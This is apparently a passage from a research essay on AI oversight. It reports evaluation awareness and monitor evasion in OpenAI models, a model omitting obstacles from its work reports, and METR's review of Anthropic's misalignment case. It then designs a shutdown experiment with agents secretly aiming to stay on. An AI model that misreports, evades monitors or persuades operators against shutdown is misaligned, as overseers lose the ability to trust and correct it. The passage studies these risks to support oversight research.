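Testers could look for signs of holding back in the model's written reasoning, but this is getting harder with OpenAI's models. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found evaluation awareness, or recognition that a test is under way, in 41.1 per cent of samples from GPT-6 Astra when it reasoned at length. OpenAI says in the model's system card that this awareness limits what its alignment tests can show, and that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Forkast, monitors that see only the model's actions work better on Astra than on Sol. That offers some reassurance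 about actions such as deleting a file, but much less about manipulation, where the model can do harm simply by telling someone that all is well.

The November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, again reports more signs that the model knows when it is being tested, and more success in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces, but in two tests OpenAI found that it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. An operator who makes decisions based on the model's reports would be worse off for such omissions, whether or not they were deliberate.

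### METR's review of Anthropic's case

Anthropic's August report relies partly on an inability argument. Its first claim about misalignment is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report acknowledges that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes or might change suddenly as models grow, and that evaluation awareness might be more common than it appears.

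METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this part of the report. In March 2026, METR (2026) had already warned, in a review of an earlier Anthropic report, that evaluation awareness might be weakening the company's alignment results. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. The reviewers based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

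Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

If a company judges the risk to be low because its models can't yet do enough to be dangerous, it needs a new judgement for each new model, and models are finding it easier to recognise the tests behind those judgements. The argument is even weaker for manipulation than for skills such as breaking into a network, because AI was already more persuasive than world-class debaters in the persuasion experiments. The company would have to argue that its operators are much harder to persuade than the public, and the published tests provide very little evidence for that.

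### What a test of the shutdown decision would need

None of the tests above has a model try to get its overseers to disable oversight, so none fills the gap that Dassanayake and colleagues pointed out in 2025. In the closest tests, Horstmann's students had nothing at stake, and the analysts who followed Claude Code's advice were judging a farm programme rather than deciding whether to disable oversight.

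A proper test would have trained operators supervise an agent doing real but recoverable work, so that stopping it has consequences. Over several months, the researchers would stage both dangerous behavior by the agent and false alarms. They would need the false alarms because an agent should talk people out of needless shutdowns, and the test has to distinguish this from resisting necessary ones.

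One group of operators would see only the logs. A second would also get messages from an agent instructed to be honest, and a third from an agent that secretly aims to stay on. A fourth group's agent would have the same hidden goal plus a record of each operator's past messages and decisions. Comparing the last two groups would show whether knowing the operator helps the agent stay on. This part of the shutdown argument has the least direct evidence.

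| Needed shutdowns, compared with the logs-only group | Needless shutdowns | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About the same | Fewer | The agent is giving useful information |
| Fewer | Fewer | Operators have become reluctant to stop it at all |
| Fewer | About the same or more | The agent is misleading operators when it matters |

Finding enough operators is a serious obstacle. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in missed shutdowns from 10 to 20 per cent, researchers would need about 200 dangerous incidents in each group. If each operator faced five, that would take 40 operators per group, or 160 in all, and probably more because one person's decisions tend to be similar. Few companies could spare that many, so several would have to pool their staff, perhaps through a body such as AISI.

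Operators would need weeks of ordinary, competent help from the agent before the first staged incident. This is expensive but hard to leave out, because the trust it builds may be what leads operators to believe a later false report. Staged incidents would also come far more often than real ones, which would keep operators more alert than usual. It would therefore be only mildly reassuring if they rarely failed to shut the agent down when they should have, and alarming if they often failed despite being more alert.

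Operators could agree in advance that an agent may mislead them at some point in the coming months, much as office staff accept fake phishing emails. The agent would not be allowed to threaten them or use their private lives. Someone outside the experiment would read the messages as they arrived and could stop the experiment. The agent would have no internet access, given what happened when AISI's test agents had it. Afterwards the researchers would explain everything to the operators, as Google DeepMind did with a video, a written account and a compulsory quiz. Employers should not see individual results, or operators would protect themselves by stopping the agent at every alarm.

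The researchers would also have to keep their results out of training data and out of reach of any AI agent, because a record of which messages kept trained operators from pressing the switch could serve as instructions for preventing a shutdown.
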